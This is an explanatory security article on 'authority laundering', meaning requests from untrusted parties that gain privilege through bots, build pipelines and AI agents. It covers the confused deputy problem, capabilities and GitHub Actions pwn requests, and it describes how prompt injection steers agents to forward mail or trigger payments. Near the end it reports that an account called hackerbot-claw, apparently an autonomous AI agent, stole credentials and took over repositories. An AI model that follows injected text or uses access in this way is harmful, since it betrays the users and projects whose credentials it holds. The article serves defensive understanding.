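# How untrusted requests gain authority through bots, build pipelines and AI agents

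## Requests, authority and automated intermediaries

Authority laundering is an informal name for a security failure in which automated intermediaries use their own greater privileges to carry out a low-privilege party's request, so that the request's origin no longer affects whether it is allowed. For example, someone with no right to change a software project writes a message, a bot acts on it, and another program acts on the bot's output. The last system in the chain receives a request from a trusted program with a valid login. This can happen without a stolen password or a broken login system.

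Norm Hardy described the simplest form of the problem, with one intermediary, in 1988, when he wrote about a compiler that overwrote a billing file because a user had named it as the output file. Longer chains of intermediaries became common once software projects handed testing and publishing to automated services, and even more common when companies began to let AI models operate other software. The name is newer than the problem and not quite settled. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of systems in which AI agents work together, uses it for an action that every step in a chain permits but that departs from what the person at the start intended, which can happen without an outsider. The name also suits older cases, in build systems with no AI, where the request came from someone who never had the right to take the action.

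### Principals, permissions and authority

A principal is a person, program or organisation on whose behalf a system acts and whose rights it can check. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined a principal as the entity that receives authorisations and "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". Accountability matters as much as rights do, because the principal's name is what investigators later find in the log. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) counts service accounts, which are used by software instead of a person, as principals alongside people, roles and machine identities. If one service account handles requests from a thousand people, the log may well show only that account's name for all of them.

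A permission is the right to perform a particular operation on a particular resource, such as reading one file or publishing one package. Gallo writes a permission as a pair (o, r), where o is the operation and r is the resource, and gives each principal a set of these pairs.

*Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, uses "permission" for what a program may do to the things it can access directly. It uses the broader term "authority" for every effect the program can bring about, including effects that other programs produce for it. Suppose Alice may read a certain system file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob then has the authority to read the file without having the permission, and neither of them has broken a rule of the system.

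Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, had already made this distinction for information. A user acquires information *de jure* by using their own right to read it, and *de facto* by getting hold of it, usually with other people's help, whether or not they ever gain that right. In one of their examples, Charlie copies a private file into a mailbox that he shares with Baker, perhaps believing that only Baker will see it. But a third user, Abel, can acquire Baker's right to read the mailbox, and so Abel reads the file as well. Charlie knew his own permissions but not how other users' permissions combined.

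### Who is calling, and whether the action is allowed

Programs usually prove their rights with a token, a digital credential that lets whoever holds it, or only a named holder, perform certain actions. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. Stricter designs tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief who copies the token cannot use it without the key. Gallo points out that these designs control who may present the token but don't determine whether the rightful holder should use it for a particular request.

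That gap is the difference between authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorisation, which decides whether the rules allow this action for this purpose. Purpose is a later addition to the definition. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. Purpose starts to matter when the program that logs in and the person who wants the result are different parties. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, gives the example of a token that permits a program to send email. The token carries no information about the task, the proper recipients or the person who asked. A mail server can therefore authenticate the program but cannot tell whether the user wanted a particular message sent.

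A trust boundary is the point where requests or data pass from parties a system trusts less to components with more rights. The system should check the requests and data at that point. The boundary does not have to match the edge of a network or company, because two programs on the same machine can have very different rights.

### Software projects and their automation

Many of the documented cases come from GitHub, a service where programmers store software and develop it together. A repository is a project's folder and the history of every file in it. According to GitHub's glossary, every user has read access to a public repository, but write access, the right to change the files, belongs to people the owner has invited. An outsider who wants a change makes their own copy of the project, called a fork, edits it and opens a pull request, which is a proposal that the project's collaborators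 accept or reject. Anyone can also open an issue on a public repository to post a question, a task or a suggested improvement.

Continuous integration is the practice of building and testing software automatically whenever someone commits a change. GitHub's service for this and similar tasks is GitHub Actions. A workflow is a file of automated steps that GitHub Actions runs when a chosen event, the trigger, occurs, such as a new pull request, a new issue or a set time of day. Each workflow consists of one or more jobs, and each job runs on a server, normally a fresh virtual machine. GitHub cites labelling new issues as an everyday use. Even in this harmless case, a stranger who opens an issue starts a program that holds some of the project's credentials.

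The main credential is the repository token. GitHub creates a new one for each job, restricts it to the repository that contains the workflow and cancels it when the job finishes, which takes at most six hours on GitHub's own machines. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, a job that runs workflow code from an outsider's proposed change gets a read-only token and no other secrets by default, while a job triggered by an event that only collaborators can set off gets fuller access. The token's short life and narrow scope limit what a thief could do with a copy, but they offer much less protection when the job itself acts on an outsider's input using its still-valid token.

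AI agents add a less predictable kind of intermediary. A concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes agents as systems that can make decisions and take actions towards complex goals with limited human supervision. Most current agents are built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. The model acts by writing structured requests, known as tool calls, to read a file, send a message or run code, and the software around it carries them out. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. An orchestrator is an agent that divides up a task, and a sub-agent is one that the orchestrator starts or directs to do part of it.

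An ordinary service account runs a stable program against resources that someone chose in advance. An AI agent picks its tools as it works, and the text it reads can change which ones it picks. In a prompt injection, the model follows some of that text as if it were an instruction from its user.

### A stranger, a triage bot and a release job

A hypothetical project has three actors, including a triage bot and a release job. The triage bot sorts incoming issues and saves its notes as files for later jobs. The release job collects those files when it prepares a new version of the software.

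| Actor | Permissions | Proof of identity |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Open an issue | Own user account |
| Triage bot | Read the project and its issues; save files | Repository token |
| Release job | Read the saved files; publish new versions | Publishing token |

The stranger opens an issue, which anyone can do. The bot logs in with a valid token, reads the issue and saves a file whose contents depend partly on what the stranger wrote. Later the release job logs in with its own valid token, reads the file and publishes a version that depends partly on it. A security officer checking the logs would find three genuine logins and no account exceeding its rights.

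The stranger has the set of permissions S, the bot has B and the release job has J. The stranger's permissions never change, but their authority can exceed those permissions. If the bot follows any instructions in an issue, and the release job follows any instructions in the saved file, the stranger can bring about anything in the union S ∪ B ∪ J, including publishing software to everyone who uses the project.

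Real programs seldom follow their input so completely, so the stranger's reach approaches the union but does not always equal it. Miller and Shapiro distinguish two ways of estimating authority. The first considers only the arrangement of permissions, so it has to assume the worst of every program, and for the invented project it gives the whole union. The second also considers how particular programs behave. If the triage bot can write only one of five fixed labels, the stranger can influence little beyond the choice of label. If the bot copies free text into a file that the release job will treat as instructions, the stranger can influence the release. The permissions are the same in both cases, so an audit of permissions alone cannot distinguish them.

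Such an audit can still rule some things out. Bishop and Snyder proved an exact condition for information to pass from one point to another in their model, and showed that a computer can test it in time proportional to the size of the system. Every route needs active parties to move the information along, because two passive objects in a row, such as two files, form a barrier. In the invented project, the issue and the saved file are both passive, and the bot is the only link between them. Removing the bot's right to read issues, or its right to save files where the release job reads them, would leave the stranger's words no path to the release, but it would also make the bot useless.

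GitHub applies a different rule when an app acts on behalf of a particular user. It shows the action as the user's, made through the app, and the app can do only what both its own permissions and the user's permissions allow. The app's authority is therefore the intersection of the two sets, whereas the invented chain produces their union. Under such a rule, the stranger's request could never lead to anything being published, because publishing is not in S.

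Applying the intersection everywhere would defeat the purpose of a triage bot, which exists to do things that strangers cannot do for themselves. Its owners want it to save notes about issues from people who have no right to save anything. The same problem affects schemes that extend the intersection to longer chains, where authority can only shrink as it passes along. For such cases, GitHub also lets an app act as a bot, independently of any user, so no user's permissions limit it. The release job has even less connection to the stranger, since nobody set it up to act on a stranger's behalf. The designers of such a system have to decide which effects an outsider's words may have, since the list of accounts and permissions does not specify this.

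### The delegation record and the influence record

Surapani and colleagues argue for keeping two structures apart. The delegation record shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The influence record shows where content came from and where it went, and so whose content influenced an action. (Their own terms are the "principal and delegation graph" and the "information and provenance graph".)

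In the invented project, the delegation record runs from the project's owners to the triage bot and, separately, from the owners to the release job. The stranger is not in it, because nobody delegated anything to the stranger. The influence record runs from the stranger's issue to the bot's file and on to the published version. A system that checks only the delegation record will approve the release, which is correct by that record alone. If the system also checks the influence record, it will detect that an outsider's text influenced the release, and can refuse it or refer the decision to a person.

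An email inbox belongs in both the delegation record and the influence record, because a user may permit an agent to read it and anyone can send text to it. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the system to decide at each tool call whether to allow the action. The delegation record determines what authority is available, and the influence record determines whether the content behind the proposed action may use it. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* proposes a similar test of whether content may influence a privileged action, regardless of whether the content is true. For example, a stranger's bug report should not be able to trigger a release, even if it is accurate.

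Authority laundering occurs when a system checks only the delegation record, or checks neither record and accepts any valid login. The second case seems to be common. Gallo writes that credentials "establish who acts, not which causal chain produced this request", and context tends to be lost at each handover, as when an orchestrator gives a sub-agent a shortened description of the task. Surapani and colleagues cite, with the caution "if representative", a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The caution is fair for a survey of this kind, but even twice that figure would leave many organisations without a complete delegation record.

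The influence record is harder to keep. A single task may involve dozens of tool calls and thousands of retrieved documents, and the resulting graph is slow to search at the moment when a decision is due. Standards bodies have started with the easier half. Booth and colleagues list access delegation and the tracking of data flows as separate areas of work, yet the six standards and protocols that they name deal with identities, access rights and connections to tools, and none is a method for recording whose text an agent has read. The project was still at the stage of gathering opinions when NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the NIST centre that runs it, announced a summary of the comments received and invited more. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the page's word for AI.)

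## The confused deputy: a program that misuses authority it holds for someone else

A deputy is a program that acts for others while holding privileges of its own. It becomes a confused deputy when it uses those privileges to do something the requester had no right to do. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which briefly describes how a billing file was overwritten about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

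### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX, and customers could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's staff later wanted statistics about which language features people used, so they made the compiler record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.

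One customer learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system correctly found that the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX and opened the file. Neither the compiler nor the operating system checked the customer's rights, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

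Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler and rejects them all. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write only to files in SYSX, but the code for writing output was older than the name SYSX, and someone with proper access to that directory might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and a programmer would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

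The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the staff granted the licence. To notice the problem, the staff would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file. A University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, reverses the order of events. In that version, the compiler can already write to the billing file, and a new feature that lets users choose the debugging file introduces the fault. In both versions, the change looks harmless when reviewed in isolation.

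To fix this, Tymshare added an operating system call that let the compiler "switch hats" by specifying which of its two authorities a request relied on. If the compiler opened the debugging file under the customer's authority, a request for BILL would fail. This solved the original case, but some of Tymshare's other programs needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of authority that did not concern files. The rules for opening a file were already hard to manage. When Hardy last wrote them down, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors", and each new clause either opened a hole in a secure program or broke a working one.

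He attributes the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources". The customer lent it authority by running it, and the licence gave it more. The compiler's programmers meant it to use the licence to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but they had no way to specify which authority to use in a request to open a file.

### Ambient authority

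*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for privileges that a program exercises without selecting them. It compares this to a door with no lock that opens whenever someone with the right to enter walks up to it. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a particular credential, and the request succeeds if any of the program's privileges allows it. Because the program cannot identify which privilege it is using, it cannot reserve that privilege for one purpose.

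Web browsers have the same weakness. Once a user has logged in to a site, the browser attaches proof of the login to later requests to that site, including requests that another site's page triggers. As Schneier on Security's *New Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks* explains, the receiving site typically verifies that a request came from an authorised user's browser, but not that the user intended it. Cross-site request forgery exploits this gap to perform actions in the user's name. *ACLs Don't* (2009) attributes the attack to the design of access-control lists, which cannot decide correctly when more than two principals interact because necessary information is lost as messages pass between them.

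### Access-control lists and capabilities

An access-control list belongs to a resource and names the people or programs that may use it. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Textbooks often derive both from one table, the access matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. For Tymshare it would look like this:

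| | Customer's output file | STAT | BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Write | None | None |
| Compiler, through its licence | None | Write | Write |

An access-control system stores each column with the file it describes, while a capability system stores each row with the user or program. Because both store the same cells, many researchers concluded that the two designs were equivalent.

Miller and colleagues call this the Equivalence Myth. They answer that the table omits how programs refer to files. The list attached to BILL points from the file to its permitted users, so a program needs a separate way to refer to BILL, normally a file name, which anybody can type. A capability points from the program to the file, so the same reference can also carry the right to use the file. The table also omits the rules for changing its cells, so two systems with identical tables can differ greatly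 in who may change them.

In Hardy's solution, the compiler starts with one capability, for STAT, which it uses to write its statistics. A customer who runs the compiler supplies a second capability, for the output file, which the compiler uses to write its debugging output. The compiler accepts no file names, and a customer who cannot write to BILL has no capability for BILL to supply. The compiler also loses its own access to BILL, which it never needed, although the solution works without that change. Miller and colleagues use a simplified story in which the compiler does have to write to BILL to charge the customer. It keeps its own capability for BILL and still uses the customer's capability for the debugging output.

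Under the property called "no designation without authority", every request that identifies a resource also presents the right to use it. This also removes ambient authority, but removing ambient authority alone achieves less. With ordinary keys, someone must choose a key to open a door, but can point to a door without having its key. A program that holds many such keys and tries each one until the door opens can still be a confused deputy. Bearer tokens are like keys in this respect, because a request can name its target in one place and present the token in another.

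*Capability Myths Demolished* also answers an objection that had discouraged people from using capabilities. Critics said that nobody could confine an untrusted program, because the holder of a capability could pass it to anyone. In an object-capability system, programs communicate only through the capabilities they hold, so Alice can pass something to Bob only if she already has a capability for Bob. Withholding that capability from Alice confines Bob. An influential 1984 argument to the contrary assumed that programs could store capabilities wherever they could store data, which most capability systems do not allow.

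Access granted through a capability can be revoked, although critics also said it could not. Alice can give Bob a capability for a forwarder, a small program that relays his messages to a resource, and later tell the forwarder to stop. Bob keeps a reference that no longer does anything. Miller and colleagues concede that both objections are correct for systems whose capabilities behave like copyable keys, so the answers support the object-capability design in particular. Hardy thought capabilities had to be the foundation of a system, because adding them to older mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both.

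### A formal test of the remedy

Miller and colleagues claimed that when a name is inseparable from the authority to use what it names, nobody can trick a deputy by naming a resource they have no right to use. They did not claim that this would make every deputy safe. Rajani, Garg and Rezk examined how much risk remains in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), using what they believed was the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks.

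They work in a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner and every piece of code has a limit on which locations it may write. The program under test contains a gap where an adversary can insert any commands, which run with the adversary's own, lower rights. The initial memory is fixed, and so is the set of locations that the adversary wants to change. Suppose that the adversary's commands c lead to a final value v in location r. The program is free from confused-deputy attacks if, for every c and every r in the set, at least one of these conditions holds:

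1. **No adversary control:** any other commands that let the program finish also lead to v in r.
2. **Direct adversary write:** some commands, running alone with the adversary's rights, could put v in r.

If the first condition holds, the adversary made no difference to the result, and if the second holds, the adversary did not need a deputy. Tymshare's compiler meets neither condition, because the contents of BILL depended on the customer's source code and the customer could not have written them there directly.

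A compiler that bills correctly also fails both. If the charge depends on the length of the source code, the customer influences a file they cannot write to. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer endorse a piece of code, declaring that the code is meant to act on an outsider's influence. The definition then applies only to stretches of the program without endorsed code. The triage bot in the previous section's hypothetical project would need an endorsement to save notes about strangers' issues.

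The definition is related to information-flow integrity. The standard form of that property, non-interference, requires that low-integrity data and code have no effect on high-integrity data. Rajani and colleagues prove that non-interference implies freedom from confused-deputy attacks and that the reverse is false. Their counterexample is a trusted program that copies an untrusted location into a protected one while the adversary has no chance to run anything. The program violates non-interference because runs that start from different memories can end with different protected values. It satisfies the confused-deputy definition because that definition keeps the initial memory fixed and varies only the adversary's commands, and here there are none.

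### Why capabilities alone are not enough

Rajani and colleagues then gave their language a strict set of capability rules. The system checks every value a piece of code computes, and stops the code if the value is a capability to write to a location the code has no right to write to. These rules prevent the attack on Tymshare's compiler, because the customer can never obtain a capability for BILL and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

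Capabilities do not stop attacks in which the deputy already has the capability it misuses. In one example from Rajani and colleagues, a deputy copies a value from a location the adversary controls into a protected one, much as a web server might pass an attacker's text to a database that the attacker cannot reach. In another, the deputy writes one of two fixed numbers to a protected location, and the adversary controls the true-or-false setting that decides which. An attack can also succeed if a capability to a protected location is already in memory when the program starts and the deputy uses it to write the adversary's value. Rajani and colleagues call what happens in these attacks implicit designation, because the adversary influences the write without supplying the capability for its target.

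They prove that capabilities prevent every attack in their language if neither the unendorsed trusted code nor the initial memory contains a capability for writing to a protected location the adversary wants. They write that these restrictions "render the language useless for almost all practical purposes". For example, a compiler that obeyed them could not keep a capability for its statistics file if an attacker might want to falsify the statistics.

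One could limit Hardy's term to cases where a program applies a right to the wrong target, and call copying bad data a failure to check input. This would be closer to his story, but it would exclude the release job in the hypothetical project, where the stranger influences the package's contents but never chooses which package the job publishes. Replacing the token with a perfect capability for that one package would not have helped.

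A programmer can reintroduce Hardy's original fault even in a capability system. In the mailing-list exchange *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that such a system could not contain a confused deputy. William Leslie replied that it could contain one, since a deputy can put its own capabilities in a table and let the client choose an entry. The client's choice is then a name that carries no right, like the file name at Tymshare. Gallo similarly notes that, in a long chain of programs, using a capability joins the target to the right for one step, but a program that keeps the capability and uses it for a later, unrelated request separates them again.

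Tracking influence closes the gap in the formal model. Rajani and colleagues prove that their language is free from unendorsed confused-deputy attacks if the system labels each value with a limit on how far its sources are trusted. Those sources include any that affected the value only by deciding which branch of the code ran. Labelling slows programs down and stops some harmless ones. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (Gallo, 2026) treats the same examples as causal paths from a request to an effect, and proves that no such attack can succeed if every step on the path keeps or reduces the authority it received. The proof assumes that the system has recorded the relevant causes. That is reasonable for a program of a few lines, but an AI model's output can depend on anything in the text it has read.

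### When the user lacks the right

AI agents have brought the confused deputy back into general discussion, with two meanings that need different defences. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal condition for one of them. They represent permissions as a set R of pairs, where (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. An agent that accesses a target for an authenticated user is a confused deputy when

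(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the human-resources database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own permissions when it should use the employee's.

Gallo's earlier paper on authority in distributed systems has a similar definition, but states explicitly that the deputy performs the operation as a consequence of the user's request. Both definitions cover too much if read literally. Tymshare's compiler wrote to STAT as a consequence of a customer's request, as the staff intended, even though the customer had no right to write to STAT. An agent that may tell employees the average salary, but no individual's, would also fit the definitions whenever it consulted the salary database. Gallo refines the definition by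 considering who designated the target, and the endorsements of Rajani and colleagues are another way to exempt intended effects.

### When a third party steers the agent

In a different case, a user gives an agent their rights to read their mail and send messages from their account, then asks it to summarize the inbox. A message from a stranger causes the agent to forward private mail to an outside address. The user had the right to forward that mail, so (user, target) ∈ R and the condition for a confused deputy is false. The stranger lacked that right but does not appear in the formula, because they never logged in or made a request to the agent.

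Siu and colleagues classify this as indirect prompt injection, which they define with a separate two-part condition. At least one source of the instructions the agent followed must be unauthenticated, and the resulting action must fail to serve the user's objective. Both parts are necessary because users often want an agent to follow instructions written by strangers. For example, an agent helping someone cook should take the oven temperature from a recipe website.

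An example from Siu and colleagues shows how much depends on the second part. A user asks an agent to order ingredients, and text on the recipe website specifies which of the user's stored payment methods to use. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the payment method. But they also stipulate that the purchase serves the user's objective, so it does not meet their condition for injection, and it also passes the part of their combined formula that deals with sources. The user's goal is too coarse a test here, because the user authorised the order but not the choice of payment method.

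Other writers apply Hardy's term to only one of these cases, and they do not agree on which. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that accepts a request from another agent without the necessary permission. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines it as an authorised agent that injected content manipulates towards an attacker's goal. The two can be called the requester variant and the third-party variant:

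| | Requester variant | Third-party variant |
|---|---|---|
| Who lacks the right | The party making the request | Someone whose material the deputy processes |
| Whose request the deputy is carrying out | That party's | An authorised user's |
| Examples | Tymshare's compiler; the salary query | Cross-site request forgery; the steered mail agent |
| Effect of checking the requester's permissions | Stops the action | Allows the action |

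The definition by Rajani and colleagues covers both variants, because their adversary is anyone whose commands influence a protected location, whether or not the deputy is working for that person. A system can detect the requester variant from the delegation record if each handover preserves the original requester's identity. To detect the third-party variant, it also needs the influence record.

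The third-party variant is also harder to prevent inside the deputy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes language models as "inherently confusable". In an SQL injection attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model, however, predicts what comes next from all the text it receives, with no built-in division between instructions and data. David C concludes that developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but probably never remove it.

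He recommends limits outside the model, including a rule from an online discussion that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. The rule treats whoever wrote the text as the requester, which turns the third-party variant into the requester variant. It would have protected the mailbox, but an agent reading strangers' mail could then do only what those strangers can do.

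A narrower grant can provide some of the same protection. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who authorises an orchestrator to summarise invoices from an inbox. A message in the inbox contains a request for payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Checking the request against what the user had granted for this task would have blocked the payment. Checking only the user's general permissions could have let it through, since the user may well have had the right to make payments.

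Common agent software does not make such comparisons by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer control which tools an agent has, and the paper calls this capability gating. None had a default check that blocks a tool call when there is doubt about its values, such as the account that receives a payment. This use of "capability" differs from Hardy's, because the permission to use a payment tool comes from the developer and the account number comes from the model's output. The target and the permission therefore arrive separately, as they did at Tymshare.

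Mellafe Zuvic tested the gap with a mock payment system. LangChain's default code carried out an unauthorised change of payout account, while an added check refused the identical call because the account was not on the operator's list of approved accounts. The check also refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was told why earlier calls were refused. It works for both variants because it does not depend on who made the request. However, it cannot determine whether the user wanted a particular payment to an approved account. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves a similar limit for leaks. If an agent may send data to a destination that outsiders can observe, no capability check that ignores the content and quantity of the data can prevent it from sending secrets there.

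## Outsiders' code and text that run with a project's credentials

Tymshare's customer could only choose which file a compiler wrote to. A GitHub workflow can give an outsider much more control, because it may run code that the outsider wrote or turn the outsider's text into commands. Either way, the outsider needs only an ordinary GitHub account, and the code or commands run with the project's credentials.

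### Two triggers for the same pull request

Maintainers usually want to test a proposed change before accepting it, which means running its code. GitHub Security Lab advises them to treat every pull request from a fork as untrusted, because an attacker can put hostile code in many parts of it. The attacker could add a test, alter the build script, or use an installation script that runs before the build.

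Jobs started by GitHub's ordinary trigger, pull_request, run the outsider's code with a read-only token and none of the project's other secrets, so hostile code has little to steal. The restriction also blocks some harmless tasks. As Houwing explains in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (2026), maintainers could not automatically label or comment on outsiders' pull requests, because both actions need write access. In 2020 GitHub added a second trigger, pull_request_target, to allow such tasks.

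Both triggers respond to the same events and look almost identical in a workflow file. Their differences involve branches, which are parallel versions of a project's files, and especially the default, or main, branch. They also involve the checkout step, a ready-made component from GitHub that copies a project's files onto the machine running the job.

| | pull_request, from a fork | pull_request_target |
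|---|---|---|
| Workflow file that runs | The version in the proposed merge, which the outsider can edit | The version on the project's default branch |
| Code that the checkout step fetches by default | The proposed merge | The default branch |
| Repository token | Read-only | Can have write access |
| Other secrets | Withheld | Available |

The project's settings partly determine whether the second trigger's token can write. Houwing writes that in February 2023 GitHub made tokens read-only by default, but only for new repositories and organisations. In older ones, tokens could still read and write almost everything in the repository until the owners changed the default.

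### From a safe default to a pwn request

With its default settings, pull_request_target is safe because every program in the job comes from the project. An outsider can start the job and supply data such as a title, but cannot change the job's steps. For example, a labelling workflow can get a list of the changed files from GitHub and choose a label without copying any of the files. The outsider then has about as little influence as the stranger had over the hypothetical triage bot that could write only five fixed labels.

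Maintainers lose this protection when they try to test an outsider's change with access to a secret. For example, some tests need a password for a private package store, which the pull_request trigger doesn't provide. Switching to pull_request_target provides the password, but the checkout step then copies the default branch, so the job tests the project's existing code instead of the proposed change. GitHub Security Lab found such workflows and described them as broken but not vulnerable. The obvious fix is a one-line change that makes the checkout step fetch the outsider's version.

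If a later step builds or tests the fetched code, the outsider's code runs with access to the project's token and secrets. In this attack, called a pwn request, the outsider is only allowed to propose a change, but their code can do whatever the job can do. GitHub has started the job correctly, the token is genuine, and the project's own workflow file tells the job to fetch the code. The missing check belongs between fetching the code and running it, because nobody has reviewed the code by then.

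Fetching an outsider's code does no harm by itself. GitHub Security Lab gives examples of safe workflows that treat the files as passive data, comparing them with the existing version or searching them for certain words. But a maintainer can easily write a workflow that runs the files without realizing it. GitHub warns that ordinary installation commands can run an outsider's code, and so can the configuration files and dependencies that come with a pull request. A job can be unsafe even if none of its steps refers to a secret, because the repository token is still in the machine's memory. GitHub Security Lab points out that the checkout step also saves a copy to disk by default.

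### Comments and follow-on workflows

Any trigger that gives a job access to secrets can lead to a pwn request. The issue_comment trigger starts a workflow when someone comments on an issue or pull request, and the job receives the project's token and secrets. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) describes bots that test a pull request when someone requests it in a comment. Unless such a bot checks who wrote the comment, an outsider can open a pull request and then tell the bot to run its code.

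The workflow_run trigger starts a workflow after another one has finished. GitHub introduced it together with pull_request_target, to let projects run untrusted code and still report the results. A pull_request workflow runs the outsider's code without secrets and saves the results, such as test scores, in a file. A workflow_run workflow then starts with write access, reads the file and posts the scores as a comment on the pull request.

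This arrangement is safe as long as the privileged workflow treats the file as data. The outsider's code can write anything into the file, including a false test score, but a false score in a comment does little damage. If the first workflow saves a program and the second runs it, the outsider's code gains access to the secrets, one step later than in an ordinary pwn request.

Some projects start the workflow only after a maintainer has read the change and attached a label, such as "safe to test", that outsiders have no permission to add. An attacker may still be able to add new code after the maintainer attaches the label and before the job starts, so GitHub Security Lab recommends labels only as a temporary measure. Datadog's *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) is more favourable and recommends them as an extra layer of protection, but concedes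 that they are not foolproof.

### Text that becomes a command

In a script injection, an outsider submits text that a workflow runs as a command. Many workflows contain short scripts for a shell, the program that carries out typed commands. A script can include a placeholder for text such as an issue's title, and GitHub replaces the placeholder with the real title before the shell starts. The shell receives a single script, with no record of which parts came from the workflow's author and which from a stranger. Because some punctuation marks separate commands in a shell, a title can be written to end the intended command and begin another.

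This can happen even if the workflow never fetches the outsider's files, so a maintainer who has avoided pwn requests can still be exposed. Titles and comments are the obvious sources of hostile text, but branch and file names also work because whoever creates a branch or file chooses its name.

In David C's contrast between SQL injection and prompt injection, script injection belongs with SQL injection, because programmers can fix it. The workflow's author can put the title in an environment variable, a named value that the script looks up as it runs. By then the shell has already worked out where each command begins and ends, so a properly written script handles the title as plain text. Datadog recommends either this or passing the text to a small JavaScript program. It also observes that engineers who carefully check user input in their applications often don't do the same in workflow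 files.

In April 2026, the Python package elementary-data had a workflow that started on comments and pasted their text into a script. Fiedler and Larson report that an attacker commented on a pull request, and the resulting commands ran with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker used the token to add a malicious file and a release tag, which marks a version for publication. The project's release pipeline handled the tag like one from a maintainer and published the package on PyPI, the main public index of Python software. According to *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026), the malicious package appeared ten minutes after the comment.

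As in the hypothetical project with the triage bot, the stranger gained the authority of every actor in the chain, because the comment workflow treated text as commands and the release pipeline did not check where the tag came from.

Both faults can occur in one workflow. In December 2024, attackers opened a pull request against Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition library, from a branch whose name contained shell commands. A workflow with the pull_request_target trigger pasted the name into a shell command, so the attackers' commands ran with the privileges that the trigger provided. The attackers used them to tamper with files that the release workflow later reused.

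Weak workflows of both kinds are common. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) describes an automated scan of the repositories behind PyPI packages. The scan found scripts that paste in text this way in 21,166 repositories and dangerous triggers in 7,025. These figures are upper limits on what an attacker could exploit, because the scanner reads only the workflow files. It cannot detect repository settings that make the token read-only or rules that require a person to approve access to a secret. Of the 49 published security advisories about GitHub Actions components, 27 concern injected text and eight concern triggers.

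Datadog found that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow vulnerable to script injection or to misuse of a trigger. The share of workflows that are vulnerable may be much smaller, because a single one is enough to count an organisation with hundreds of repositories. But attackers can use automated tools to search for that one workflow.

### Two campaigns in 2026

The first large automated campaign of the year came from a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on one of Anthropic's Claude models. In *hackerbot-claw*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, Sharma (2026) dates the account's activity from 21 February to 2 March. The account opened at least 12 pull requests and targeted at least seven repositories. On 1 March, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) warned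 open-source projects that the campaign was scanning public repositories and stealing credentials.

The opening of Sharma's analysis counts at least four repositories in which the attacker's code ran, but the summary counts at least six. The evidence is stronger for some targets than for others.

The clearest compromise was at Trivy, a widely used security scanner. A pull_request_target job ran code from a fork and exposed a long-lived token, which the attacker used to take over the repository. Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, confirmed the damage.

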